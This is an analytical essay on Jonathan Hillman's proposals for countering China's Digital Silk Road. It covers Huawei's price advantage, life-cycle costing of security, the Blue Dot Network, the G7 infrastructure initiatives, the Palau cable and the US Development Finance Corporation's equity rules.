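# Jonathan Hillman's proposals for US competition with China's digital infrastructure

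## Why Hillman thinks bans are not enough

Jonathan E. Hillman is an American policy analyst who writes about how the United States should compete with China in building the world's digital infrastructure: mobile networks, undersea cables, data centers, city surveillance systems and satellites. He argues that bans and security warnings will not stop developing countries from buying Chinese networks, because those countries buy largely on price, and that the United States and its allies therefore have to offer affordable alternatives.

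Hillman made his case against relying on bans while he was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank where he worked from 2016 to 2022 and ran a project tracking Chinese infrastructure abroad. He then served on the secretary of state's policy planning staff and later, until 2024, advised the secretary of commerce. He is now senior fellow for geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations.

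Hillman has written two books on the subject. *The Emperor's New Road* (2020) covers the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), the program of infrastructure lending and construction abroad that China launched in 2013. *The Digital Silk Road* (2021) grew out of his feeling that he had overlooked digital infrastructure. He told The Wire China (2021) that visitors to the Greek port of Piraeus look at the ships and containers and overlook the network, which Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, had rebuilt.

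### The Digital Silk Road and the campaign against Huawei

The Digital Silk Road, which Chinese officials first mentioned in 2015, is the technology part of the Belt and Road Initiative. Nobody certifies projects as part of it, and Hillman uses the name loosely for a set of activities.

The Digital Silk Road label has since faded, but the business has grown. Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025), in *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, the final report of a project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counted only 16 countries that had signed Digital Silk Road agreements, with no new ones since 2020. Yet by 2022 Chinese technology and telecommunications firms had investments or projects in at least 165 countries. Chilukuri and Scanlon call this activity "state enabled". Companies mostly choose the projects, and the state helps with subsidies at home, diplomacy and sometimes loans. Huawei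 alone reportedly received $75 billion in government support between 2008 and 2018, which largely explains its low prices.

During Donald Trump's first term, US officials set out to keep Huawei out of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. They told other governments that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy, and tried to rally them around "clean" suppliers. Washington also used export controls. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted American sales to Huawei, and in 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American tools. These controls limit Huawei's own supplies, but Hillman's argument is mostly about the buyers of its equipment, whose choices a ban restricts.

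### "Cheap, and it works"

Hillman answered the campaign in a *Financial Times* essay of July 11, 2019, which CSIS reprinted as *Fear Won't Stop China's Digital Silk Road* (2019). He thought officials were wrong to build their case on the risk of spying, though he did not dispute that risk. Even some of the richest democracies were hesitating to pay more for non-Chinese 5G, he argued, so warnings about spying were unlikely to persuade poorer countries. He took the argument further in his 2021 book, in the late-2021 *Foreign Affairs* article "Huawei Strikes Back", and in testimony to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China.

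Hillman's argument starts with price. He testified in *Techno-Authoritarianism* that Chinese suppliers won their share of developing markets by charging 20 to 30 percent less than their competitors, and he put Huawei's share of Africa's 4G networks at roughly 70 percent. In *China's Digital Silk Road in Indonesia*, Rakhmat (2022) reports a discount in the same range there, compared with firms such as Nokia. The equipment also works for the most part, and Chinese firms have sold it in places that Western companies passed over, from Afghanistan to rural America.

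Another reason is that people put other needs ahead of information security. Someone who has just got a mobile signal cares more about reaching a doctor and the size of the bill. Hillman thinks elites do the same, and his example is the African Union. In 2018, news reports said Huawei servers at the African Union's headquarters had sent confidential data to China every night from 2012 to 2017. The organization still signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in May 2019.

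The story is weak evidence about price. As Hillman himself pointed out, China financed and built the headquarters and is the African Union's leading patron. The African Union may have kept its supplier as much out of deference as to save money.

His other example is Glasgow, an isolated town in eastern Montana whose phone calls run over Huawei equipment. Hudson (2022) notes in *The Digital Silk Road*, a review of the 2021 book for the defense journal *PRISM*, that many residents did not know this. They wanted a connection at a reasonable price. Because they didn't know who made their network, Glasgow doesn't show that people would knowingly give up security for a lower price. It does show that Huawei gains customers by serving places other companies have neglected, even in the United States, which was warning other countries about Huawei.

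The last step in Hillman's argument is that the longer a country keeps a cheap but vulnerable system, the more it costs to replace. Operators often build 5G on top of their 4G networks, so a company that bought Huawei equipment for 4G pays extra to switch suppliers. Hillman adds that more than half of the world's population growth to 2050 is expected to be in Africa, where Huawei is already the incumbent. Western firms that wait for these markets to become rich will find competitors already established there.

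Hillman still accepts that the United States should ban untrusted equipment from its own networks and lobby its allies to do the same. Abroad, he wants Washington to contest and prevent some Chinese projects and to welcome others that help a country grow. His 2019 essay gives no rule for telling them apart, and one is needed because almost any network can be called both useful and risky. Chilukuri and Scanlon later proposed contesting a technology where it shapes a country's digital future, where the outcome matters to US and allied interests, and where the United States and its allies have a reasonable chance of matching the Chinese offer.

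### Putting a price on security

The 2021 testimony ends with 15 recommendations in three groups. Four would strengthen US tools such as the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the government agency that lends to and invests in private projects abroad. Seven would expand affordable alternatives, with measures such as training in Open RAN, a way of mixing radio equipment from different suppliers, and satellite internet for poor countries. The other four would exploit China's weaknesses.

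Three of Hillman's 15 proposals are meant to make security count when governments buy digital systems. He wants the United States to help governments compare the full cost of a system over its life, because the quoted price of a Chinese project often leaves out operation and maintenance. He also argues that warning about a security breach is not enough, and that someone should estimate what it would cost, publicize the figure and include it in the cost-benefit analysis.

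He also wants Washington to expose false claims about performance, such as those made for surveillance systems in Kenya and Pakistan, where crime rose or cameras broke down. He would encourage countries to pass laws requiring them to publish government contracts. China negotiates privately with one country at a time, so a buyer can't see what its neighbors paid.

An example with invented figures shows how the pricing would work. A government compares two networks over ten years. The cheaper one costs $75 million to buy, 25 percent less than its $100 million rival, but it costs $7 million a year to run, compared with $6 million for the rival. A serious breach would cost the government $120 million, and the chance of one over the ten years is 20 percent with the cheaper network and 5 percent with the rival.

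| Illustrative cost over ten years, $ million | Cheaper bid | Rival bid |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 75 | 100 |
| Operation and maintenance | 70 | 60 |
| Expected breach loss | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 169 | 166 |

The cheaper bid ends up costing $3 million more overall. Its price is $25 million lower, but it adds $10 million in running costs and $18 million in breach risk.

Small changes reverse the result. If a breach would cost this government only $50 million, the gap in expected losses shrinks to $7.5 million, and the cheaper bid wins by $7.5 million. This is likely because much of the harm from espionage falls on others. A ministry in a poor country may lose little when China reads its mail, even if the US government is very concerned. The cheaper bid also wins if the country already runs Huawei equipment and must spend more than $3 million replacing it to work with the rival's system.

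Interest rates matter even more, because the discount arrives at once, while running costs and breaches come later. If those costs are spread evenly over the decade, a government that discounts them at 10 percent a year should value the rival's $28 million of later savings at about $17 million, well short of the $25 million it would pay up front. Poor countries tend to face high borrowing costs, so the cheap network can be the right purchase for them even after they account for running costs and breaches. Counting security costs will correct the estimate of a buyer who left them out, but if the alternative still costs more, someone has to lower its price, which the rest of Hillman's program addresses.

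There is some evidence that life-cycle costs do strain buyers. A representative of Safaricom, Kenya's largest operator, told CNAS researchers in Nairobi that Huawei's contract prices kept rising, at one point by 7 percent in a year, and that Safaricom had few alternatives in the short term because it depended on Huawei's closed system. In Brazil, industry experts described towns that had agreed to operating fees they could not keep paying. Training officials to foresee such bills is cheap, and the US Trade and Development Agency already does it through its Global Procurement Initiative, which Chilukuri and Scanlon want to expand. The breach figure is harder to estimate, and Hillman gives no estimate in his testimony.

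### What the field studies found

"In much of the world, cost trumps security," Hillman told the commission. In 2025, CNAS researchers published studies of Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia that tested a similar claim through visits and interviews. Chilukuri and Scanlon thank Hillman for commenting on a draft of the final report, so it is not a fully independent check on his ideas. The interviews are still the best available evidence, and they partly support him.

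Kenya fits Hillman's argument best. Experts there told the CNAS team that the country first "looks West" for technology and turns to China when Western products are neither affordable nor convenient. When the United States warned about Huawei's role in Kenya's 5G in 2021, the minister responsible called such questions political posturing. Convenience deserves as much weight as price, because Huawei sells the whole system, from routers to cloud computing, with financing. Pressure has also played a part. Safaricom's former chief executive recalled that when he tried to cancel a stalled Huawei contract in the 2000s, a minister warned him that he was endangering Chinese aid.

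Indonesian officials did consider security, but the Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that they ranked it below development and the need for cybersecurity training. That is close to Hillman's own ranking of needs. Price was not the only other influence. The CNAS study of Indonesia (2025) points to early Chinese investment in local start-ups, corruption and personal networks. The Strategist's *Indonesia is hooked on Huawei* puts cost first, alongside training programs and ties with officials and operators. These other influences limit what pricing security can achieve. Comparing life-cycle costs helps an official who wants the best deal for the public, but it does not restrain one who has a side business with the bidder. Publishing contracts might help with that problem.

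The Brazil study (2025) supports Hillman on tactics. It warns that stressing the risks of Chinese technology without offering a compelling alternative will alienate Brazilians and entrench China further.

Poverty cannot explain why Huawei equipment is everywhere in Saudi Arabia's telecommunications networks. The kingdom is rich, and its leaders strongly prefer the best product available, according to the CNAS study (2025). Chinese firms moved quickly when the government wanted to expand its networks, and they benefited from years of quarrels between the kingdom and the United States. So even a rich government can give security low priority.

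One reason may be that buyers do not trust US warnings. Some officials told Chilukuri and Scanlon, "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese." Chilukuri and Scanlon add that Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance had damaged US credibility, and that many governments saw the campaign against Huawei as an attempt to protect America's own access to data. If that is right, buyers will also distrust an American estimate of what a Chinese breach would cost. Hillman's plan would work better if the buyer's own auditors, or a development bank, made the estimate.

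### The case for bans and export controls

Restrictions have done more than Hillman's slogan about fear would suggest, as he partly concedes in "Huawei Strikes Back," where he acknowledges that the American campaign hurt the company. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, after the chip controls crippled its smartphone business. The United States didn't have to persuade developing countries of anything to achieve this.

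Undersea cables are a second example. In 2022 the United States used sanctions and financial inducements to push HMN Tech, formerly Huawei's cable business, out of a contract for a line between France and Singapore. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that HMN Tech built nearly one in five new cables between 2020 and 2024, but that its share of the world total, about 7 percent, may fall to 5 percent, probably because of such efforts. Cable projects are vulnerable to sanctions because they need many partners and cautious lenders, any of whom may be scared off, but Washington still used financial inducements as well.

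AI chips are the clearest success for controls. Until July 2025, Huawei did not export its Ascend 910B chips because it could not make enough of them, so other countries could not buy cheap Chinese systems that needed them. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips and then retracted the statement.

Bans in rich countries also leave more customers for Ericsson and Nokia, the European firms that would have to supply any alternative. But by 2025 only 17 countries had fully barred Huawei or ZTE, its smaller Chinese rival, from their 5G networks, and many governments that restricted the two companies exempted existing contracts. The restrictions also pushed Chinese suppliers toward the markets Hillman worries about. In late 2024 Ericsson's chief executive warned of "sharply increased competition" from them in Latin America and Europe and expected to lose more deals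 on price.

Huawei has meanwhile recovered much of its strength. According to Chilukuri and Scanlon's 2025 report, it has 31 percent of the world market for telecommunications equipment, including China, compared with 15 percent for Nokia and 13 percent for Ericsson. It spent $25 billion on research in 2024, more than a fifth of its revenue, and received nearly $800 million in direct government grants, three times the 2019 figure. Hillman was therefore right that bans would not be enough for mobile networks in developing countries. If his claim is also meant to cover chips and cables, he generalized too quickly, because there the United States or its allies control something the Chinese supplier needs.

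Offering an alternative may not work either. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned to build a $1 billion data center in Kenya, and the CNAS study of Kenya described their partnership as a model to expand. In May 2026, Akwagyiram reported in *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* that Kenya's president had confirmed the project would not go ahead.

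## Working with allies: the Blue Dot Network and Build Back Better World

Hillman does not think the United States can supply affordable alternatives to China's digital infrastructure alone. China has 1.4 billion people and a government willing to subsidize exports, so in his 2021 testimony Hillman called for a US-led coalition of wealthy democracies. Seven treaty allies would add scale: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Together the seven spent more than China on research and development, he noted, and were forecast to account for about a fifth of the world economy in 2030.

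Hillman wants the coalition to stop its members' companies from undercutting each other. In the 1980s and 1990s, American and allied telecommunications firms competed so hard to enter China that Chinese officials could demand access to their technology in exchange for access to the market. A company that refused would have lost the sale to a rival, so only an agreement among governments could have helped. He also wants the coalition to give companies a commercial reason to sell in poor countries, which they otherwise neglect for larger and richer markets.

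The history is good evidence for joint limits on what companies hand over to China. It is weaker evidence for joint selling in Africa or Asia, where Ericsson, Nokia and South Korea's Samsung compete for the same contracts. If the coalition subsidizes a network in Kenya, one company gets the order and the other companies' governments help pay for it. Hillman does not explain how the members would resolve that conflict.

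### Terms for Europe and India

Some European leaders fear American technology companies more than Chinese ones, because Europe has no company of similar size. Hillman proposed that Washington reduce some of this friction by passing a national privacy law in line with the European Union's, encouraging more competition in the digital economy, and adopting the global minimum corporate tax that governments negotiated through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies. He also wanted the United States and Europe to work together at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and to elect the American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as its head.

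Bogdan-Martin won in September 2022. The tax fared worse, since President Trump withdrew American support for the agreement in January 2025.

Competition is the term that fits least well with the rest of Hillman's program. He wants American companies to build on their lead in cloud computing, but three of them hold more than half of the world market, and that concentration is part of what worries Europeans. He does not say what "greater competition" would involve. Rules that let customers change cloud providers easily might serve both aims, but breaking up the largest providers could weaken the companies he is counting on to compete with China.

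Hillman proposes a stricter bargain for India. He calls it the critical swing state in the competition over networks, and in 2019 it bought about 40 percent of its telecommunications equipment from China. But India shuts down the internet more often than any other country, and it had stayed out of international talks on e-commerce and data flows. Under his roadmap, India would make reforms in return for the coalition's help with manufacturing, connecting its citizens and winning customers abroad. India has little reason to accept conditions, however, because the coalition cannot do without it. India had already left Chinese suppliers out of its first 5G trials without any such deal.

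Hillman also proposed letting European allies count some spending on digital infrastructure toward the 2 percent of GDP that NATO members had promised to spend on defense. The spending would have to be on infrastructure that NATO communications directly use, such as certain 5G systems. He cites Lindsay Gorman, who had put forward the idea in *Defense One* in 2019. A government short of the target could then pay more for non-Chinese equipment and count the spending toward it. The risk is that governments relabel ordinary telecommunications spending as defense and buy fewer weapons, which is presumably why he limited the idea to systems with a direct NATO use.

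In June 2025, NATO governments raised their target for defense and related spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. They agreed that up to 1.5 percentage points could go to purposes such as protecting critical infrastructure and defending networks. This may help pay for secure networks in Europe, but it does not help the poorer buyers who are Hillman's main concern.

### How the Blue Dot Network is supposed to attract investors

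The United States, Japan and Australia announced the Blue Dot Network in November 2019. It would certify infrastructure projects that meet high standards. Three months later, Hillman and his colleagues Matthew Goodman and Daniel Runde examined it in CSIS's *Connecting the Blue Dots*. They compared it to LEED, the label for energy-efficient buildings.

Certificates are meant to attract pension funds and insurers, which hold trillions of dollars and want steady long-term returns. A fund considering a road in one country and a cable in another has to investigate each from scratch. If an independent auditor has checked both against the same criteria, and the contracts follow a standard form, the fund can compare them quickly and spread its money over many projects. Goodman, Runde and Hillman describe this as developing infrastructure into an asset class. A certificate settles doubts about the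 project itself, but the local currency can still fall and customers may be too poor to pay.

They liked the idea but saw many problems with it. Someone had to turn broad principles into a checklist an auditor could use, and they expected the negotiations to take a couple of years. Developing the criteria took three years. According to the UK government's *Blue Dot Network launched to increase infrastructure investment in emerging markets*, six governments formally established the network in April 2024. In May, Blue Dot Network (2024) released the criteria in a framework it had tested on eight pilot projects.

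Blue Dot Network's *Certification* explains that the framework draws on more than 80 existing standards. Among other things, sponsors must choose projects and award contracts on the basis of life-cycle cost, as Hillman wants buyers to do. Applicants assess themselves and submit evidence, which one of three private firms (SGS, Bureau Veritas or Ricardo) then checks. This probably makes audits cheaper, but it leaves much of the work to the applicant.

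Goodman, Runde and Hillman also worried that quality would slip after construction began. Blue Dot addresses this by requiring projects to renew their certificates within five years, or within two years of opening if they were certified before they opened.

They also expected trouble with Europeans, who would probably insist on strict environmental rules and might refuse to certify any coal plant. The framework covers greenhouse gas emissions and climate risk. Blue Dot Network's *About us* lists Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom as governing members, alongside the three founders. These seven governments fund and supervise a secretariat at the OECD in Paris. France, Germany and Italy, the other European members of the G7, are not on the list.

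The three would have let China join if it met the standards and kept to them. They argued that this would test China's promises, and that Asian countries would prefer a scheme that did not make them choose sides. China has not become a member. The themes that Blue Dot lists for its audits do not include cybersecurity or the trustworthiness of suppliers, so a government cannot tell from a certificate whether a network comes from a trusted vendor, meaning one unlikely to expose it to a hostile state. Hillman's idea of putting a price on security would need a separate security assessment.

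They pressed hardest on why a government buyer in Papua New Guinea or Myanmar would "jump through these hoops." As incentives, they suggested cheaper loans or a guarantee that would give the borrower two more years to repay. Neither is part of the certification process as Blue Dot describes it. A certificate may bring prestige and reassure lenders, but it does not ensure a lower price for a buyer who needs one.

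Blue Dot Network (2025) announced its first four certificates in April 2025, and Blue Dot Network (2026) announced five more in May 2026.

| Year | Certified project | Country | Stage when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Eurasia road tunnel | Türkiye | In use |
| 2025 | Águas do Rio water and sanitation | Brazil | In use |
| 2025 | El Dorado airport | Colombia | In use |
| 2025 | Second undersea cable | Palau | Not yet in service |
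| 2026 | Lake Victoria freight ferry | Uganda and Tanzania | In use |
| 2026 | Hwaseong water treatment plant | South Korea | In use |
| 2026 | São Paulo electric ferries | Brazil | Adding new ferries |
| 2026 | Zafarana wind and solar plant | Egypt | Planned |
| 2026 | Angololo dam and irrigation | Kenya and Uganda | Planned |

Most of these projects were funded before they applied, so the certificate cannot have attracted the original investors. It might still help the owners refinance or raise money for something else. The Egyptian plant and the Angololo dam are better tests of whether certification attracts investment, because they have not been built yet. In May 2026 Blue Dot was setting up a working group to help certified projects reach private investors, which suggests that certification still does little to bring in capital. Only one of the nine projects, the Palau cable, is a communications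 network.

### Build Back Better World and its successor

In June 2021 the G7 leaders announced Build Back Better World (B3W), an infrastructure initiative for poorer countries with digital technology as one of its four areas. Goodman and Hillman argued that month in CSIS's *The G7's New Global Infrastructure Initiative* that public money would never be enough and that the G7 had to attract private investors, who were staying out of poor countries because the likely returns did not justify the risks.

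Their main recommendation was for the G7 to help pay for project preparation, the engineering, legal and environmental work needed before a lender will consider a proposal. In developing countries, this work often costs 5 to 10 percent of the whole project. For a $30 million cable, that would be $1.5 million to $3 million, spent before anyone knows whether the cable will go ahead, and a poor government may not want to take that risk. They also recommended helping governments negotiate contracts and compare life-cycle costs, and having a central coordinator in Washington.

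They warned that leaders in developing countries would weigh the prestige of a G7 project against more public scrutiny, higher initial costs and a longer wait. China often promises speed and low upfront costs. They said the G7 would need incentives to compete but did not specify any for the buyer. Goodman's *U.S.-European Cooperation on China and the Broader Indo-Pacific* (2021) was more specific about incentives for investors, such as guarantees that cover losses beyond a set amount. It also suggested starting with pilot projects whose groundwork was complete, so that the benefits would show quickly. Later that year Hillman, testifying alone, asked that the pilots emphasize digital infrastructure, which often costs less and takes less time than large transport and energy projects.

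According to the analysis, the G7 countries gave nearly $113 billion in aid for infrastructure abroad from 2015 to 2019, and their private investors put roughly $22 billion into infrastructure in developing countries. Goodman and Hillman write that the same aid would "unlock more than $200 billion over five years" if the G7 met a "mobilization target of 80 percent," which they take from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm.

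That total almost certainly includes the aid. If each dollar of aid brings in 80 cents of private money, $113 billion of aid attracts about $90 billion, for a total of $203 billion. (If private money made up 80 percent of the total, the total would be $565 billion.) Investors were already putting in $22 billion, so meeting the target would add about $68 billion over five years. Even this would be hard to achieve, because private investment had come to about 19 cents per dollar of aid, and some of it would have happened without any aid.

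Goodman and Hillman also cite the Asian Development Bank's estimate that developing Asia needs $26 trillion of infrastructure in the fifteen years to 2030. If the G7 kept up the $203 billion pace for all fifteen years and spent it all there, it would cover just over 2 percent of that need. The G7 therefore has to choose a few projects where its money makes a difference, which is a reason to favor cheap ones.

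A year later the G7 renamed the initiative the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment (PGII) and set a goal of $600 billion over five years, with $200 billion of it from the United States. In CSIS's *Future Considerations for the Partnership on Global Infrastructure and Investment*, Conor Savoy and Shannon McKeown called it a repackaged B3W and thought it looked less ambitious than the original, with its $40 trillion figure. But that figure was the White House's estimate of what developing countries needed, and nobody had promised to raise that much.

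The new goal was very ambitious, at more than four times the $135 billion that infrastructure received from G7 aid and private investors in 2015-19, although PGII also covers other projects, such as a vaccine factory in Senegal. Because the goal combines public and private money, governments could miss it without breaking any particular promise on aid. Savoy and McKeown called the plan a gamble and wrote that using official finance to draw in private capital remained "more promise than reality."

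They also relied on the US Agency for International Development to improve conditions for investors, but the Trump administration closed that agency in 2025. The five years end in 2027.

One of the first PGII projects was an undersea cable between Singapore and France. Washington had just pushed HMN Tech out of the project, so this alternative to Chinese infrastructure depended on the kind of pressure that Hillman considers not enough on its own.

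### Should the West build infrastructure at all?

The journalist Howard French had a different objection to B3W. In a July 2021 episode of Brookings' trade podcast, *Dollar & Sense*, he argued that the West would do better to compete where it already has an advantage than to follow China into infrastructure.

Hillman's preference for digital projects answers much of this objection, because the West is already strong in several digital fields. By his figures, the three largest suppliers of undersea cables are based in the United States, Europe and Japan and hold nearly 90 percent of the world market. American companies also lead in cloud computing and low-orbit satellite internet.

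The answer is weaker for mobile networks, where Chinese suppliers are cheaper, and for city surveillance, where Hillman says only China has competitive companies at every step. French would advise leaving those markets alone. Hillman can reply that the West cannot safely ignore a country's mobile network, because it affects the country's later choices. But he is then asking governments to pay to compete where they are behind.

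### The Palau cable

Palau, a Pacific island country, got its first undersea cable in 2017 and wanted another in case that one failed. By May 2020 the Belau Submarine Cable Corporation had only enough money for a fallback plan, which was to buy the right to connect to a junction on Echo, a cable that Google and Meta were planning between the United States and Southeast Asia. The corporation then asked the American, Japanese and Australian ambassadors for help in building the whole branch from Echo to Palau at once.

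BSCC's *Second Cable for Palau becomes a reality* (2021) reports that the lenders signed eight months later. They were two Australian public lenders, the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation, and Sumitomo Mitsui, a private Japanese bank whose loan was insured. The plan also used American grants and money from Palau's compact with the United States. NEC of Japan supplied the cable. The Marianas Business Journal puts the cost of the branch at $30 million.

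Australia's infrastructure fund for the Pacific (AIFFP) lent to Palau on generous terms. According to the fund's *Expanding digital connectivity in Palau via a submarine cable system*, the larger part of the loan, about US$7 million, runs for 19 years at 2.55 percent, and Palau repays nothing for the first nine. Allies can use such terms to lower the price of an alternative to Chinese infrastructure. The governments also divided the work much as Hillman would like, and a private bank took part.

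BSCC expected service to begin in 2023, and crews were laying the branch by June 2022. But the branch could not carry traffic until Echo, the main cable, was working, and Echo was late. BSCC's chief executive told Islands Business that Singapore's regulator had added requirements for Echo, including a survey of sea grass (*Palau's 2nd Submarine Cable to activate in 2025*). When Blue Dot certified the project in April 2025, it said that the cable "provides uninterrupted access to critical services," but the branch was not yet connected to Echo. The US Federal Communications Commission did not give BSCC permission to make the final splice until May 2026, according to its *Actions Taken Under Submarine Cable Landing License Act* (2026). That permission ran until November 4.

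The Echo cable reached Singapore on July 31, 2026. A week later Ma (2026), in *Google and Meta's Echo Cable Lands in Singapore*, reported that only the stretch between California and Guam was operating, which excludes Palau. The allies had agreed on a loan package quickly, but more than five years after the financing Palau was still waiting for its second connection, so Hillman's claim that digital projects take less time does not hold here. Sharing a private company's cable kept the branch to Palau cheap, but it also meant that the allies did not control when the branch would open.

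Palau is also an easy country for the allies to win over because it recognizes Taiwan instead of Beijing and has close ties to Washington. The project therefore provides little evidence of whether the allies could win over a government that has a cheap Chinese offer.

Australia, Japan and the United States finished another cable in 2026. AIFFP's *Landmark six-nation partnership delivers East Micronesia Cable* describes a 2,250-kilometer line that gives Nauru, Tarawa in Kiribati and Kosrae in the Federated States of Micronesia their first undersea connection. The cable cost A$135 million, of which Australia paid about A$65 million, and serves a little over 100,000 people. These islands could hardly have paid for it, at roughly A$1,300 a person, without donors.

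## Paying for alternatives: the Development Finance Corporation and other US agencies

Palau could afford its cable because other governments lent or gave it much of the money. The main American agency for financing such projects is the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which Congress created in 2018 and which opened at the end of 2019. It replaced an agency that could lend and insure but not buy shares in companies. Hillman wanted the DFC to use its new power to buy shares, and to put more of its money into digital networks.

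### How a DFC loan could change a buyer's choice

The DFC lends to projects and guarantees bank loans, so that banks lose less if borrowers default. It insures investors against political risks such as war, expropriation or a ban on taking money out of the country. It can also buy minority equity stakes in companies or investment funds. Equity suits a young internet provider that could not start repaying a loan until it had more customers.

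A low-interest loan can offset a higher purchase price. Take two networks like those in the earlier invented example, one costing $75 million to buy and $7 million a year to run, the other $100 million and $6 million. An operator that borrows the full price of the first for ten years at 10 percent pays $19.2 million a year, including running costs. If the DFC lends it the full price of the second at 6 percent for the same term, it pays nearly the same, $19.6 million. But Huawei often sells with financing, and if a Chinese seller arranges a 6 percent loan for the first network, the operator pays only $17.2 million a year.

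The DFC has limited ability to respond by lending more cheaply. Under the 2018 act, printed in GovInfo's *Title 22*, it must tie its interest rates to a benchmark such as the yield on Treasury bonds and set its fees to minimize the government's costs. It can offer lower rates than the high ones banks charge in poor countries, but Congress did not design it to subsidize the price of a network.

### Why buying shares counted as giving money away

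In a February 2020 CSIS commentary, Goodman, Runde and Hillman complained that the White House budget office was treating the DFC's first $150 million for equity like foreign aid that nobody would repay. Hillman's early 2021 CSIS essay, *Competing with China's Digital Silk Road*, urged the Biden administration to use the DFC's equity power for digital infrastructure. Later that year, he asked Congress for new budget rules for equity, a senior DFC official in charge of digital investments, and a larger digital share of the agency's portfolio.

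Runde, Romina Bandura and Janina Staguhn explained the budget rule in CSIS's *The DFC's New Equity Authority*. When the DFC buys $100 of shares, it uses up $100 of its appropriation, as if it had made a grant. If it later sells the shares at a profit, the money goes to the Treasury and the DFC cannot reinvest it.

Loans follow a different rule, set by the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990. The government estimates what a loan will cost it over the loan's life, in today's money, after counting repayments, interest and fees. The DFC needs an appropriation only for that estimated cost. If it is 5 percent of the loan, $50 million supports $1 billion of lending.

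The table applies both rules to $150 million. The last two rows assume that the DFC sells its shares after ten years and that the government discounts the proceeds at 4 percent a year.

| Illustrative use of $150 million | Cost counted per $100 invested | Investment supported |
|---|---|---|
| Loans with a 5 percent expected cost | $5 | $3 billion |
| Equity, counted as a grant | $100 | $150 million |
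| Equity at expected cost, if $100 of shares sells for $130 | $12 | About $1.2 billion |
| Equity at expected cost, if $100 of shares sells for $80 | $46 | About $330 million |

Counting only expected losses would more than double the DFC's buying power even if its investments did badly. But the expected loss depends heavily on a guess about what the shares will sell for in ten years, and an agency that wants to invest more has a reason to guess high. The guess is also harder to check than it would be for a loan, because shares in a private company have no repayment schedule or end date and often no market price.

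*Reauthorizing DFC* (2025), a primer from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that budget officials have another reason for caution. They track how much money leaves the government in a given period, so they count a share purchase as spending even if the shares later do well. The primer still favors changing the rule because it effectively treats every investment as a total loss.

An earlier American program suggests that such investments end up somewhere between a total loss and a profit. After the Cold War, the United States gave $1.2 billion to ten funds that invested in Central and Eastern Europe. According to Runde, Bandura and Staguhn, the funds returned $400 million to the Treasury some 20 years later and left $1.3 billion to permanent institutions. That is a return of less than 2 percent a year if the money was invested for the whole period. The government paid much more than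 that to borrow in the 1990s, so the funds cost taxpayers something, but far less than a grant of the same size. Hillman was right that the rule is unrealistic. On this record, Runde and his colleagues seem too hopeful in expecting a diversified portfolio to make a profit, although the funds' founders had not expected large returns.

The rule also made the DFC compete with other aid programs for money, since buying shares left less for HIV medicine or disaster relief. The Trump administration requested $450 million for equity in fiscal 2021, enough for 45 to 90 typical deals in low-income countries but too little to invest in large infrastructure on a significant scale.

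### What Congress changed in 2025

President Trump signed the annual defense act on December 18, 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). The act also renewed the DFC's authority through 2031. The Center for Global Development's *DFC Reauthorization* and the Energy for Growth Hub's *Five things to know about DFC reauthorization* (2025) describe the main changes.

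| Rule | Before | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on total loans, guarantees, insurance and equity | $60 billion | $205 billion |
| DFC's maximum share of a project's equity | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Money from selling shares | Goes to the Treasury | Stays in a DFC equity fund |
| Deals the DFC must report to Congress first | Above $10 million | Above $20 million |
| Staff it can hire outside federal pay scales | 50 | 100 |
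| High-income countries | Closed, except for some energy projects | Open, within limits |

Congress used the equity fund to work around the accounting rule instead of changing it. The first purchase still uses a dollar of appropriations for each dollar of shares, but the DFC can reinvest whatever it gets back. Congress authorized $5 billion for the fund but still had to appropriate the money. It had not done so when DFRLab's *DFC reauthorization is here* (2026) appeared in January.

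Runde, Bandura and Staguhn warned in 2020 that such a fund would postpone the problem, because development lenders usually wait five to ten years to recover an equity investment. If Congress supplied the full $5 billion and the DFC invested $1 billion a year, the fund would be empty after five years, when the earliest investments might just be starting to pay off. So Hillman has got part of what he wanted on equity.

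The law did not create the senior digital post Hillman asked for. It kept a chief development officer and added a chief strategic officer for deals that serve national security. DFRLab found no requirement in the law for teams that specialize in a sector such as internet infrastructure.

Congress gave digital projects an advantage, but mostly in rich countries. The DFC cannot invest in the 20 countries with the highest income per person, except in energy, critical minerals, and information and communications technology, including undersea cables. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are exempt from this ban. In any high-income country, the DFC can pay for at most a quarter of a project, and its total exposure to such countries cannot exceed $20.5 billion. These rules do not make networks cheaper in poorer countries such as Kenya or Indonesia. The statute, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *§9621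 Authorities Relating to Provision of Support* (2026), reserves a quarter of the equity fund's money for projects with high development scores but sets aside no share for digital projects.

Whether the digital share grows as Hillman requested therefore depends on which deals the DFC chooses to make. The DFC's investment slowed considerably in fiscal 2025, according to the Center for Global Development. In January 2026, DFRLab still listed an increase in connectivity deals among the signs of success to watch for.

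### Bigger, but still cautious

The higher ceiling, which Hillman had not asked for, matters less than its size suggests because the DFC would have to invest much faster to use it all. The Carnegie Endowment put the agency's portfolio at nearly $49 billion in late 2025, leaving room for another $156 billion. To reach the ceiling by the end of 2031, the DFC would have to add about $26 billion a year after repayments. It invested roughly $50 billion in its first five years.

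The DFC's attitude to risk limits it more. Current and former staff told the Council on Foreign Relations that the agency hesitates to take the financial risks its purpose requires. It judges investments one at a time, so a single failure looks like a mistake even if the overall portfolio is doing well. In *DFC 2.0*, Hruby (2025) also argued that risk aversion and complex procedures hold the agency back.

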